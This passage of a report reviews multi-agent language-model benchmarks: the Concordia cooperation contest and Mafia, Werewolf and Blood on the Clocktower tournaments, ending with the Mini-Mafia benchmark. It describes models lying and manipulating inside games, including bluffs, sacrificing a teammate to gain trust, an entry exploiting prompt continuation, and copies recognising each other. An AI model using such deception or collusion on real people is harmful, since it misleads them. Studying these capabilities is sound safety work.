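The model predicted scores about as well as ordinary linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. All three generally beat the simplest possible prediction, that an agent will always get its own average score, but for some agents all three did worse. The tags and substrates contain some information about how an agent will do, but the profiles are reliable for only some agents.

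The problem with the tags also affects the persuasion result. An agent that beats the baseline at nearly everything except haggling would appear in this model as a good persuader. Smith and colleagues inferred persuasion ability from scores and tags, and did not measure how often an agent changed another player's mind.

A language model also read the conversation logs and rated each agent from 1 to 5 on traits such as fairness, empathy and consistency. Agents with higher ratings tended to earn higher returns. The common failures were getting distracted from the task, making selfish decisions and losing sight of the goal. But a language model may give too much credit for good manners. In one summary, it praised the "strong interpersonal skills" of a fruit buyer called Ivy Mossheart, though she had left without a deal after complimenting the seller's produce and making small counteroffers.

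### How some of the agents worked

Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, won the contest with an agent called taehun_cgcal. Cha's lab writes in *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024* that before the agent acts, it considers the reward it expects from the action and the common ground between the agents. If workers were deciding whether to strike, for instance, it might work out that one wants higher wages, another is afraid of losing a day's pay, and both would welcome a raise. It would then have a reason to argue for a strike, though its own expected reward would discourage it from striking alone.

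Avinaash Anand Kulandaivel's fluffyagent_v16 came second. The agent first writes a structured description of the situation and the other players from its few observations. It then prompts the model to reason about that description as a trusted advisor who knows some game theory and expects people to be only partly rational. A final component combines all this and chooses an action.

Hyeonggeun Yun's agent came third. It uses an idea from behavioral economics called loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. The agent gives every available action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picks the one with the smallest expected loss.

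This rule can lead an agent to reject a good gamble. In the earlier Stag Hunt, the stag is worth 4 with a partner and 0 without, while the hare is worth 3 if the partner goes for the stag and 1 otherwise. If the partner has a 70% chance of going for the stag, the stag is worth 2.8 on average and the hare 2.4. But if the agent assigns a loss of 8 to going home with nothing and 2 to settling for a hare, the stag's expected loss is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. That is more than 2, so the agent goes after the hare.

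Even so, cautious agents did well. Of the six best entries on the held-out scenarios, three were built to avoid risk or loss: Yun's agent, larg_best_option_agent, and super_agent, which combined a fixed risk-averse strategy with reasoning about what others think. Perhaps caution kept them from ruinous deals with uncooperative strangers. But caution did not guarantee a good result, since another entry with "loss aversion" in its name finished one point below the rational agent.

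MegaMind ranked first on the held-out scenarios. Its designers started from the view that no single strategy suits every interaction, and they call the agent a mixture of experts. The experts are personalities, and the agent chooses among them, based on what it has seen so far, to counter the players it faces.

The strangest entry, peace_agent, repeated other agents' stated plans back to them in altered form to exploit language models' tendency to build on whatever is already in their prompt. For example, a seller might answer an offer of one coin with "so we agree on about one and a half", hoping the buyer's model would continue from that price. Its designers described the contest as a zero-sum competition, although the organisers had tried to avoid making it one. A ranking by individual returns would still reward the trick if it worked. No agent of that name appears in the final rankings,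 so its result is unknown.

Secret AIgent and Sherlock both tried to recognise copies of themselves. They finished below the rational agent, at 1460 and 1441, so the method gave them no obvious advantage, even in a contest with a resident mode.

It is hard to say which part of a scaffold made the difference. The winner may have succeeded because of the idea of common ground, or simply because its prompts were clear. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) describe how a researcher could test this by replacing one component, such as the planning component of an agent that keeps failing at negotiation, and seeing whether the agent improves. Smith and colleagues report no such experiments on the entries.

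The teams' survey answers offer a few hints. Teams that had tried other core ideas before settling on one had an average rank of 10.4 (lower is better), compared with 22.0 for those that hadn't. Teams that rated their coding skill higher tended to rank better (a correlation of −0.81), while those that rated their experience with language models higher tended to rank worse (+0.48). These figures come from at most 20 teams rating themselves. The correlation for skill with open-source code is −0.95, which is so close to perfect that it probably rests on very few answers.

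### The leader that finished last

In the last stage, the five best entries and the rational agent played one another. The organisers calculated new Elo ratings for these matches.

| Agent | Elo on held-out scenarios | Lead over rational agent | Elo in final six | Lead over rational agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 87 | 1561 | 102 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 | 100 | 1538 | 79 |
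| Yun's loss-aversion agent | 1562 | 85 | 1533 | 74 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 89 | 1476 | 17 |
| Rational agent | 1477 | | 1459 | |
| MegaMind | 1588 | 111 | 1433 | −26 |

MegaMind went from first place to last, and the agent that had been fourth won. The raw ratings make the fall look somewhat larger than it was. They average 1500 in both rounds, so an agent that moves from a field of 26 to one with only strong opponents tends to get a lower rating even if it plays just as well. The lead over the rational agent is a fairer comparison. By that measure, three finalists stayed roughly where they were and two fell sharply.

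The winner's rise is less surprising given that only 26 points separated the top five on the held-out scenarios, so any of them could easily have come first. MegaMind and super_agent lost nearly all their advantage, or more than all of it, when they met other entries, and that loss needs explaining.

One possible explanation is MegaMind's design, which chooses a personality to counter each type of opponent. This should work well against background players with simple habits, but the other finalists adapted to what they saw and may not have fitted any type. An agent that looks for common ground doesn't need to sort opponents by type. This explanation fits super_agent less well, although that agent also adapted a fixed strategy to each kind of scenario.

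Another possible explanation is the ranking. In the first round, background players weren't ranked, so a focal agent lost nothing when one of them did well out of a deal. In the last round, every partner was also a rival in the ranking. If the organisers scored both sides of a match, an agent that made generous concessions would have raised its rivals' scores and dropped in the Elo table, even if it was cooperating well.

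Chance must have played some part too. The leader of a large field has usually had some luck, so MegaMind would probably have slipped back in any second round. Good luck in the first round would explain a fall towards the other four entries, but a fall below the rational agent would also take some bad luck in the second. That is possible, since the final field was small and the Elo tables have no error bars.

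Smith and colleagues also ranked the final six with three voting rules, which treat the results as ballots. All three rules gave the same top three as Elo, in the same order, so the winner's success doesn't depend on the ranking method. However, they put MegaMind fourth, ahead of super_agent and the rational agent. One of the rules, Copeland's method, counts how many opponents an agent beats more often than it loses to them, and MegaMind beat both of these agents. Elo also reflects how often an agent wins, so MegaMind's narrow wins over these two may have counted for less than its heavy losses to the top three. An Elo rating based on both rounds together puts MegaMind fifth, 32 points above the rational agent.

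There is therefore good evidence that MegaMind lost to the top three, but it is much less certain that it was worse than the baseline. Finding out why it lost would require the results for each pair of finalists over many repeated matches and a record of which personality MegaMind chose and when.

The paper wrongly states that the winner was never among the top five during evaluation, though the same sentence gives its Elo rank as fourth. The winner did rank lower in the full field under some of the other methods, which may be what Smith and colleagues meant.

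### Overfitting and a changing test

Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher during development than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overfitting, meaning that teams had tuned their agents to the public scenarios. If so, the low average is partly a result of that tuning and doesn't show the most that a scaffold could get out of this language model. But the evaluation was also harder because some of the held-out background players were not inclined to cooperate, while all the public ones were, so even an agent with no overfitting might have scored lower.

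The public leaderboard probably encouraged tuning. Teams watched which agents were at the top and adjusted their own. Some tried to guess a rival's method from the agent's name, and a few chose misleading names to prevent this. Rankings fluctuated so much that several teams aimed for steady results rather than an occasional high score.

In the survey, teams also complained about errors in the tutorials, incomplete logs, a leaderboard that failed to update properly and difficulty reproducing the official evaluation on their own machines. Some felt that the Elo scores did not match their own idea of cooperation. Others said that changes to the evaluation model partway through the contest had disrupted their comparisons with earlier results.

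The release notes confirm that the test kept changing. On 8 October 2024 the developers changed how a common memory component retrieves memories, and warned that many agents might behave differently as a result. The notes list State Formation, one of the five substrates, as added only on 19 October, more than a month into the development phase. The Cooperative AI Foundation's original call for entries, *Cooperative AI Contest*, scheduled that phase to end on 31 October, which would have left teams twelve days to work with the new substrate. The organisers extended it to 15 November. Two days before the new deadline, the developers fixed a bug that had kept some players from seeing the outcome of certain steps.

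An agent can't learn whom to trust if it doesn't see what the others did. Some of the design choices teams made in October may therefore have been responses to a software fault. This matters more for general lessons about which designs produce cooperation than for the final ranking, where all the agents ran under the same conditions.

Smith and colleagues also point out that every scenario used only text, so the contest could not test cooperation through gestures or images. A more important limit is that the contest used a single language model, Gemma 2 9B. By late 2026 that model is far behind the best ones, so the contest's scores cannot be used to estimate what current agents can do.

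### Concordia after the contest

Google DeepMind has since rebuilt the library. In version 2.0, released in July 2025, the game master consists of interchangeable components, as the players do. Simulations can also save their state after each turn and resume from it later. An experimenter could more easily study a puzzle like MegaMind's defeat by stopping a negotiation, replacing one of the agents and continuing from the same point. Version 2.1, released the following month, added a marketplace component for trading goods.

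Much of the interest has moved from contests to simulation. The United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026), for example, presents a web application for setting up Concordia simulations of social life without writing code. There appears to have been no second Concordia contest and no published rerun of the 2024 entries on a current model.

It is unclear how such a rerun would turn out. A current model should produce less meaningless output and follow the plan it has just announced more reliably, but it wouldn't necessarily be more cooperative. *CoopEval* (2026) tested recent language models in social dilemmas with no added rules to support cooperation. All the modern ones defected throughout, whatever their size and whether or not they reasoned at length before answering, and they mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs.

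*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, by Tewolde, who also took part in the Concordia contest, reports more than 50,000 decisions by six models. The experimenters changed the rules of the interaction but kept the models and the underlying games the same. A score of 0 is the outcome when everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative outcome, so the scores can't be compared with the contest's 0.426.

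| Rule added to the game | Average performance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.072 |
| Players see a partner's recent record, and the records of those the partner met | 0.227 |
| Players see only the partner's own recent record | 0.321 |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 0.587 |
| Players can hand their decision to a mediator | 0.695 |
| Players can sign contracts that transfer payoffs | 0.801 |

In theory, each of these rules is enough to make cooperation a stable choice for selfish players. But the models used contracts far better than reputations, and extra information about reputations made things worse. Tewolde suggests that this is because a contract states what each action will cost, whereas an agent has to interpret a history. The Concordia contest varied only the scaffold, and its agents had to cooperate mostly through talk and past behavior. On this evidence, changing the rules might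 have raised their scores more than a better scaffold could.

The choice of model can also make a large difference. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found a 48-fold difference in cooperation between recent models. Four models from Anthropic cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, and two small ones from OpenAI between 1.5% and 6.3%. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size or reasoning ability did. This is hard to reconcile with *CoopEval*, where the modern models always defected. A model's willingness to cooperate probably depends heavily on how the experimenters set up and word the game, which is a reason to test it in many situations, as Concordia does.

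The same study found that models which cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not demand less when they bargained. If this also holds for agents in Concordia, a score averaged over scenarios about strikes, pubs and fruit stalls combines abilities that don't necessarily occur together, and two agents with the same score could be good at different things.

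## Tournaments of full hidden-role games: Mafia, Werewolf and Blood on the Clocktower

A game of Mafia or Werewolf ends with one team winning, so nobody has to judge how cooperative or persuasive a player was. But leaderboards use these team results to rank individual models, so the meaning of a model's win rate depends on who the other players were and how many games it played. The public tournaments that have run since March 2025 differ on both points.

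### An early Mafia site

In March 2025 a developer who goes by Guzus set up a website where different language models played Mafia against one another in the same game. Each game had two mafia members and a doctor among the villagers, and visitors could read every transcript. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI bots now play Mafia with each other on public website*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won 100% of its games as mafia. It also had the best record as a villager, winning 45% of those games.

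The article doesn't say how many games lie behind the 100%, and a short run of wins is weak evidence. Suppose a model's true win rate as mafia is 70%. The chance that it wins every game it plays is then 0.7 multiplied by itself once for each game:

| Games as mafia | Chance of a perfect record |
|---|---|
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 20 | less than 0.1% |

A leaderboard also draws attention to whichever model has been luckiest. If ten models with a true win rate of 70% each play five games as mafia, the chance that at least one wins all five is 84%.

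Even the best villager won only 45% of its games, so the mafia must have won most of the time, whichever models played them. The towns were weak. None of the models really understood the doctor's role, and some could barely keep a secret. In one game an older open model, Mythomax, announced that "as Mafia" its main goal was to protect itself and eliminate the other mafia member, and Claude noticed at once. When the others voted Mythomax out, it named its partner, a Llama-based model called Hermes 3. A loss for Hermes in that game would be weak evidence of how well it can lie.

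### Foaster's Werewolf round-robin

Later in 2025 the French startup Foaster.ai ran a more controlled tournament, in which seven models each played every other model ten times. That makes 21 pairs and 210 games, with 60 games per model. One model played both werewolves and the other played all four villagers, and the two models changed sides over the series. (The news site The Decoder writes that each pair played ten games per role, which would make 420 games, but it also gives the total as 210.)

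One villager was a seer and another was a witch, who had one potion to save the wolves' victim and one to kill a player. Before the first night, Foaster also had the players elect a mayor, who would break tied votes. In ordinary Werewolf, players have almost no information to discuss on the first day. With an election, they already know who wanted the job and what reasons everyone gave for their votes.

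OpenAI's GPT-5 lost only two of its 60 games, a win rate of 96.7%, so it won at least eight of its ten games against every opponent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 63.3%, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, came last with 15%.

Foaster also gave each model one Elo rating as a wolf and another as a villager. A single win rate can hide a large difference between the two. A model that won all 30 of its games as the wolves and only 6 of 30 as the villagers would have the same 60% win rate as a model that won 18 in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strongest as a villager, where it reasoned carefully and defended itself well.

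Win rates say nothing about how a team won, so Foaster added several other measures. One is how often the wolves succeeded in manipulating the village, counted separately for the first and second days:

| Model | Overall Elo | Manipulation, day 1 | Manipulation, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1492 | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1261 | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1130 | 53% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 980 | 14% | 0% |

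Foaster attributes the decline to information building up during the game, which makes lies harder to maintain. That is plausible, since each new claim has to fit everything the player said before, but the two columns don't cover the same games. If the wolves kill a villager on the first night, get a second voted out the next day and kill a third on the second night, only one villager is left and the wolves win before a second vote. The second-day rates therefore leave out the wolves' quickest wins and cover only the remaining games, in which the witch may have saved someone or the village had already caught a wolf.

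Foaster tracked villagers' self-sabotage (damage to their own side) and how often they removed a wolf on the first day. Self-sabotage is hard to separate from manipulation, because when villagers vote out their own seer, the vote doesn't show whether the wolves argued well or the villagers reasoned badly.

To help identify the cause, Foaster could ask players before and after each message whom they intended to vote for. If three villagers plan to vote for Bob, a wolf speaks, and two of them switch to Alice, the wolf's message probably changed their minds. Foaster also recorded each player's private reasoning next to its public statements, which helps distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

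The private reasoning can reveal the plan behind a bluff. Kimi-K2, playing a wolf called Hugo, asked on the first day why the wolves had attacked Alice. Nobody had mentioned the attack, and only the wolves and the witch could know about it, because the witch had saved her. When Alice pointed this out, Hugo claimed to be the witch. Its private notes show that it was counting on the real witch to stay silent, because contradicting the claim would reveal her to the wolves. The bluff gained some time, but the real witch eventually ended it with her second potion.

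Foaster's games also included a wolf that sacrificed a teammate to look more trustworthy. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and it reappeared a year later in a more complicated game.

### Werewolf in Kaggle's Game Arena

In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, added Werewolf to Game Arena, a public platform where models play games against one another. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, gives two reasons for choosing it. The first is that assistants will need to communicate and negotiate with people and other agents when information is incomplete. The second is safety, because every model has to play both villagers and werewolves, so the tournament tests how well it detects manipulation and how well it manipulates, without harming anyone.

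On the leaderboard of 22 January 2026, Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, credits them with noticing when players' votes contradicted their public claims and using this to build agreement among the villagers. The leaderboard lists the models by "equilibrium rating" and average cost per game. Kelly doesn't give the number of games or the margins of error, so the size and reliability of Gemini's lead are unclear. The ranking is also almost a year old, and Google has since moved on to Gemini 4.

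### Clocktower Radio's mirrored games

Blood on the Clocktower is similar to Mafia but more elaborate. The evil team consists of a Demon and its minions, who all know one another. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and each night the Demon kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon, whether or not it has executed any minions.

In Blood on the Clocktower, every player has a different role with its own power, and dead players can keep talking. Many good roles receive information, but it is not always reliable. The Empath, for instance, learns how many of the two nearest living players are evil, but the number may be false if the Empath is drunk or poisoned. The good team therefore has to consider both whether a player is lying and whether an honest player has been misled.

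Each game in the online tournament Clocktower Radio has eight players, with one model controlling each team. According to Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, every match consists of two games with the same roles, and the models swap teams for the second. If the roles favor evil, each model benefits once.

Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026) records that only on 17 April 2026 did the developers start using the same random seed for both mirrored games, so that they have the same setup. At the end of April they also fixed a bug in the handling of poison that had caused some games to end incorrectly.

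The scaffold strongly influences play. An ordinary program runs the game and offers the models only legal actions. The models have to compress their memories to a fixed size, because the game's designers balanced it for people, who forget things. They also have to consider several possible "worlds" before they act, for example one in which the Empath is telling the truth and another in which the Empath is poisoned. Clocktower Radio reports that this last requirement significantly improved play for all models, even those that already reason at length. The results therefore depend partly on the scaffold, as in the Concordia contest, although here all the models share the same one.

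By mid-May 2026, Clocktower Radio had results from 1,560 games between 27 models. (Some of these are the same model with different reasoning settings.) The good team had won 60% of the games. These are some of the entries:

| Model | Wins as good | Wins as evil | Rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 83% | 50% | 1737 ± 72 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69% | 62% | 1712 ± 73 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 (Medium) | 76% | 60% | 1699 ± 57 | 3 |
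| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 1684 ± 77 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 40% | 1617 ± 70 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 37% | 1218 ± 93 | 25 |

The margins of error are too wide for the exact order at the top to mean much. If the errors are independent, the data can't separate the leader from any of the next seven models. At the start of May, Kimi K2.6 was first and MiMo second, but Clocktower Radio listed only 34 matches for one and 26 for the other. Less than two weeks later, they had swapped places.

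MiMo, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, ranked first because it was very good at finding the Demon. As the evil team it won only half its games, a lower rate than several models ranked below it. DeepSeek V3.2 did very badly on the good team but won more than a third of its games as evil. Perhaps a model that reasons poorly can still win some games as evil because its lies only have to confuse the other players, while the good team has to work out who the Demon is.

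More reasoning usually helped. Five models appear on the leaderboard twice, with different amounts of reasoning, and four of them rated higher with more reasoning. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which rated 93 points higher on low reasoning than on medium.

### Patel's Blood on the Clocktower benchmark

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used the same game for a tournament in November 2026. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games in which copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. Patel spent about $20,000 running the models.

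OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February. With that gap, Astra should win about 92% of games between the two. Patel concludes that models became much better within a few months at staying coherent over a long game, coordinating with other agents and reasoning about strategy.

Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, an article for the hosting company Donweb, reports that OpenAI's advantage came from the good role, because its models were more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. As the evil team, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost level. On this account, the gap between the two companies in the ranking mostly reflects how hard their models are to fool, rather than how well they lie, which Patel's title emphasises.

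Clocktower Radio's figures don't show the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 won less often than GPT-5.2 at its medium setting, by 10 percentage points as good and 20 as evil. The tournaments also disagree about another pair. Blanco reports that Astra was 580 points ahead of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from March, which puts GPT-5.4 about 150 points behind Opus 4.6. On Clocktower Radio, GPT-5.4 was 64 points ahead of Opus 4.6, even at a low reasoning setting. Clocktower Radio's margins of error are too small to explain a reversal of that size on their own. The two tournaments use different scaffolds, and a model may do better in one scaffold than in the other.

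This is a good reason to distrust small differences in either ranking, but a 430-point gap is much harder to dismiss. It is several times larger than the usual margins on Clocktower Radio and more than twice the difference between the two tournaments over GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6.

#### The game with the sacrificed Baron

In one of the games Patel describes, Astra played the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 played the good team. Astra's Demon was called Harper, and one of its minions, Alex, had the Baron role.

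1. Harper claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that begins the game with a clue about who might be evil. A false Investigator has to accuse somebody sooner or later.
2. Alex sent Harper a private message and proposed itself as the target. "I'm expendable," it wrote, especially if an Undertaker could see its role and so support Harper's story. The Undertaker is a good role that learns the true role of an executed player. The Baron's power takes effect while the game is being set up, so Alex no longer had to be alive to be useful.
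3. Harper accused Alex, and the good players executed Alex.
4. The real Undertaker used its power and told everyone the truth, that Alex had been the Baron. It concluded that Harper's information must have been real.
5. Harper became the most trusted player at the table. It went on killing good players at night, and the evil team won.

The Undertaker's information and Harper's accusation were both correct, but the good team mistakenly treated the correct accusation as proof that Harper was honest. Evil players know who their teammates are, so they can make correct accusations whenever they like.

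How much the good team should have trusted Harper depends on how often evil players give up one of their own. Let *h* be the chance that an honest Investigator's accusation turns out to be right, and *e* the chance that a false Investigator's does. Then

odds that Harper is honest, after the accusation proves right = odds before × *h*/*e*

An honest Investigator knows that one of two players is a particular minion, so a guess between them is right half the time, and *h* = 0.5. Suppose the good players start out thinking Harper is three times as likely to be honest as not. If evil players accuse a teammate only 5% of the time, the odds rise from 3:1 to 30:1, and trusting Harper is sensible. If they do it half the time, the odds stay at 3:1, because the Undertaker's discovery is no evidence of Harper's honesty either way. Accusing a teammate works best against players who don't expect it. A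 model that has learned to expect it should be harder to fool, which fits Blanco's description of OpenAI's models as more sceptical of isolated evidence.

The sacrifice also hurt the evil team less than it would have in Werewolf. In Foaster's games, giving up a wolf meant losing half the team. In Blood on the Clocktower, the evil team can survive without its minions, and the good team was executing the Baron instead of the Demon. More impressively, the minion came up with the idea of sacrificing itself and predicted which good role would later make the sacrifice help the evil team.

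#### The Saint's bargain

In another of Patel's games, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team and Opus 4.6 the good team. One good player, also called Harper, was the Saint. If the players execute the Saint, evil wins immediately, so good players are usually very reluctant to vote against anyone who claims that role. The good team had correctly identified Jules as the Demon, but did not know that one of the minions could become the new Demon if Jules died.

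The minion joined the attack on Jules, arguing that if the game continued after the execution, Jules couldn't have been the Demon and the town should execute Harper next. The Saint, sure that Jules was the Demon, called this a "fair deal". Jules used its last words to remind the others to stick to the deal.

The argument has a gap, because the game would also continue if Jules was the Demon and had an heir. If the good players were 80% sure that Jules was the Demon and put the chance of an heir at 25%, the probability that Jules was the Demon and had an heir would be 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The probability that Jules was not the Demon would also be 0.2. There would then be an even chance that Jules had been the Demon, so the game continuing is not a good reason for the town to execute a player who could lose them the game.

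Patel writes that the games also show the limits of current models in long-horizon strategy and reasoning. The Saint's bargain is a fair example, at least for Opus 4.6. The Saint agreed to a rule for the next day without checking all the ways the first day could end.

### An earlier experiment with shallow cooperation

Patel's games showed much more teamwork than an earlier experiment with the same game, played by Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. Evil players in that experiment knew their teammates and could message them privately, but they hardly cooperated beyond asking for one another's votes.

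The experimenter read a few dozen of the games, looking for two tactics that human players would consider basic, and found no evil team that used either. In the first, the Demon, who learns three good roles that nobody holds, passes them on to its minions so that they can safely claim them. In the second, the Spy, a minion who learns everyone's role, tells the Demon which good players are the most dangerous.

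The experimenter then changed the prompt to advise evil players to message each other and share the unused roles. They began to do this but went no further. Spies recorded everyone's roles in their private notes but still didn't share them. Haiku, the weakest of the three models, was the only one whose evil players contacted each other without being told to, and their messages contained little useful information.

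By contrast, Astra's Baron offered to die for a plan that depended on another player's future discovery. Newer models may be better at teamwork. Blanco's figures partly support this, since a gain of 580 points between two OpenAI models in six months is hard to attribute to anything but the models. But a model can also get a higher rating by being harder to fool, and Blanco attributes OpenAI's advantage to this.

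The scaffolds also differed. In the earlier experiment, players had four chances to act each day, and the program cleared their history every night except for their notes. Small changes in wording mattered too. Players argued about whether dead players could really send messages until the experimenter renamed them "ghost players".

The earlier experimenter described typical play in a few dozen games, while Patel picked out plays that stood out among several hundred. Patel's examples show that current models can coordinate in this way, but not how often they do. Counting private messages that contain useful information, or plans that need two players to carry out, would give a better comparison, especially if the older models also played Patel's version of the game.

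The earlier experiment also found that players accepted one another's faulty reasoning, a weakness that applies to any group of similar models. In one game, an Empath reported that both of its neighbors were evil, and the Demon falsely objected that this was impossible. Another player replied with an argument about the Spy that was unrelated to the Demon's mistake, and five others repeated it almost word for word. In a different game, a trusted player invented a rule, and three teammates accepted it and voted accordingly, though they happened to be right about who the Demon was.

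### Who fills the seats

The tournaments differ most in how they assign models to players.

| Tournament | The table | Who fills the seats | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzus | Two mafia, a doctor and villagers | Different models, mixed | Not reported | Win rate on each side |
| Foaster | Two wolves and four villagers | One model per team | 210 | Elo, overall and for each side |
| Kaggle Werewolf | Werewolves and villagers | Not described by Kelly | Not given by Kelly | Equilibrium rating |
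| Clocktower Radio | Eight players | One model per team, then swapped | 1,560 by mid-May 2026 | Bradley–Terry rating, similar to Elo |
| Patel | A good team, and a Demon with minions | One model per team | 386 | Elo |

The main advantage of giving each team to one model is that the result is easy to interpret. When Astra's team beats a team of Opus 4.6, no third model can have caused the win. When a team mixes models, each model's result depends heavily on its teammates. Suppose a strong mafia player wins 80% of its games with a capable partner and 40% with one like Mythomax. Its record mostly reflects how often it got each kind of partner. The organisers can average this out by changing partners at random, but that takes many more games, and each game costs money.

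However, a game played with a team of copies tests only how well a model works with itself. Copies tend to interpret hints the same way and favor the same plans. When Astra's Baron proposed its own sacrifice, the Demon receiving the message was also Astra. A different model playing the Demon might have ignored the message, or defended Alex out of loyalty and ruined the plan.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. If five villagers each have a 70% chance of picking the right suspect, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. If all five always pick the same suspect, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Five Claude players who repeat an irrelevant argument about the Spy are much closer to the second case. A village of different models might therefore do better, even if some were weaker.

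Using one model per team may also reveal who is on which team. If every good player is a Claude model and every evil player a GPT model, the two teams may have recognisably different writing styles. A player could then guess who is on its side from word choice and sentence length, without considering what anyone has claimed. This would be similar to the passphrase that lets the town expose the mafia in Carminati and colleagues' work, except that nobody would have to agree on it beforehand. The idea is plausible, since two Concordia entries deliberately tried to recognise copies of themselves, but none of these tournaments has shown that it affects the results. Swapping teams in a mirrored game doesn't remove the problem, because the two styles are still on opposite sides.

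In one of Foaster's games, similarity did hurt a team, though through behavior rather than style. Two wolves played by xAI's Grok 4 kept defending each other, and when one ran for mayor, only it and its partner voted for it. The villagers, all played by a Qwen model from Alibaba, remarked on how closely the pair acted together. They voted one wolf out, and the witch poisoned the other the following night.

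In Concordia's terms, a team of copies is closest to resident mode, where the focal agent mostly plays with copies of itself, and a mixed table is closer to visitor mode. MegaMind fell from first place to last once it faced other entries, so a ranking from one setting may not hold in the other. A company that plans to run many copies of one model together may learn more from Patel's design. Testing how an agent will deal with other companies' agents requires mixed tables, preferably with organisers replacing one player at a time and keeping the others the same.

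## Mini-Mafia: separate measures of deceiving, disclosing and detecting

When the town loses a full game of Mafia, the result doesn't show why. The detective may have kept quiet, the villagers may have disbelieved a good report, or the mafia may have killed the right player on the first night. Separate ratings for the two sides, like Foaster's, help only partly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was strongest there as a villager, but it played both the seer and ordinary villagers, so its rating doesn't show whether it was better at reporting what it knew or judging what others said.

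The Mini-Mafia Benchmark, by Davi Bastos Costa and Renato Vicente, simplifies Mafia so that a single conversation decides the game. Its paper, *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, first appeared in September 2025. The current version, from May 2026, contains a largely new analysis of the same games. No published evaluation appears to have the exact name "MafiaBench".

### One conversation among three players

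Mini-Mafia has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. The night actions are fixed, with the mafioso killing one of the villagers at random and the detective investigating the mafioso. Of the three players left, the detective knows everyone's role, the mafioso doesn't know which of the other two is the detective, and the villager knows only its own role.

The three players talk for two rounds, in random order, with at most 200 characters per message. Then each votes for someone to arrest, without seeing the other votes. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the villager decides the game. To win, the mafioso has to deceive the villager, the detective has to get the truth across, and the villager has to work out which of them is lying.

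The fixed night puts the detective at a disadvantage, because the program chooses whom to investigate and the detective's memory contains only the result. In several of the games that Costa and Vicente print, the villager asks why the detective picked that player, and the detective has to invent a reason. Claude Opus 4.1 said it had chosen at random and Grok 3 Mini said it had followed a gut feeling, and both lost their games.

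The players also don't know that the night is fixed so that the detective always investigates the mafioso. If they did, a mafioso who claimed to be the detective and to have investigated anyone else would be exposed. In one game, the real detective accused a DeepSeek mafioso, which replied that it was the detective and had found the third player innocent. That player, a villager also played by DeepSeek, knew it was innocent and took this as confirmation of the mafioso's claim. But once the real detective had spoken up, the mafioso could work out that the remaining player was a villager. The good team made a similar mistake when Astra's Demon correctly accused its own Baron.

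### A formula for the mafia's chances

The May 2026 version proposes that one equation predicts the result of any line-up:

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Here *p* is the probability that the mafia win, and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 50%. Each model has three numbers. *m* measures how well it deceives as the mafioso, *d* how well it discloses as the detective, and *v* how strongly it responds, as the villager, to the difference between the two speakers. Solving for *p* gives

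*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*v*(*m* − *d*)))

| | *v* = 1 | *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafioso stronger (*m* − *d* = 1) | 73% | 88% |
| Evenly matched (*m* − *d* = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Detective stronger (*m* − *d* = −1) | 27% | 12% |

A villager with *v* = 0 votes at random, and one with a negative *v* tends to side with the weaker speaker. For any given villager, the formula is a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into ratings.

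Costa and Vicente derive the formula from three assumptions. The first is that the result depends on the two speakers only through the difference *x* = *m* − *d*. The second is that the villager votes at random if *x* = 0, and the third is that the villager also votes at random if *v* = 0. Expanding logit(*p*) to second order in *v* and *x* gives a constant and terms in *v*, *x*, *v*², *x*² and *vx*. The second assumption removes every term without an *x*, and the third removes every term without a *v*, which leaves only the *vx* term.

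When the mafioso is the stronger speaker, raising *v* from 1 to 2 in the table raises the mafia's chances from 73% to 88%. A villager who scores higher on detection is then easier to fool, because a high *v* helps whichever speaker is more convincing, liar or not. In the usual sense of detecting lies, a good detector should do better than chance even when the liar and the truth-teller are equally skilled, but the second assumption rules this out. The paper also calls *v* "sensitivity", which describes it better than "detection".

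### Thirty numbers from 14,000 games

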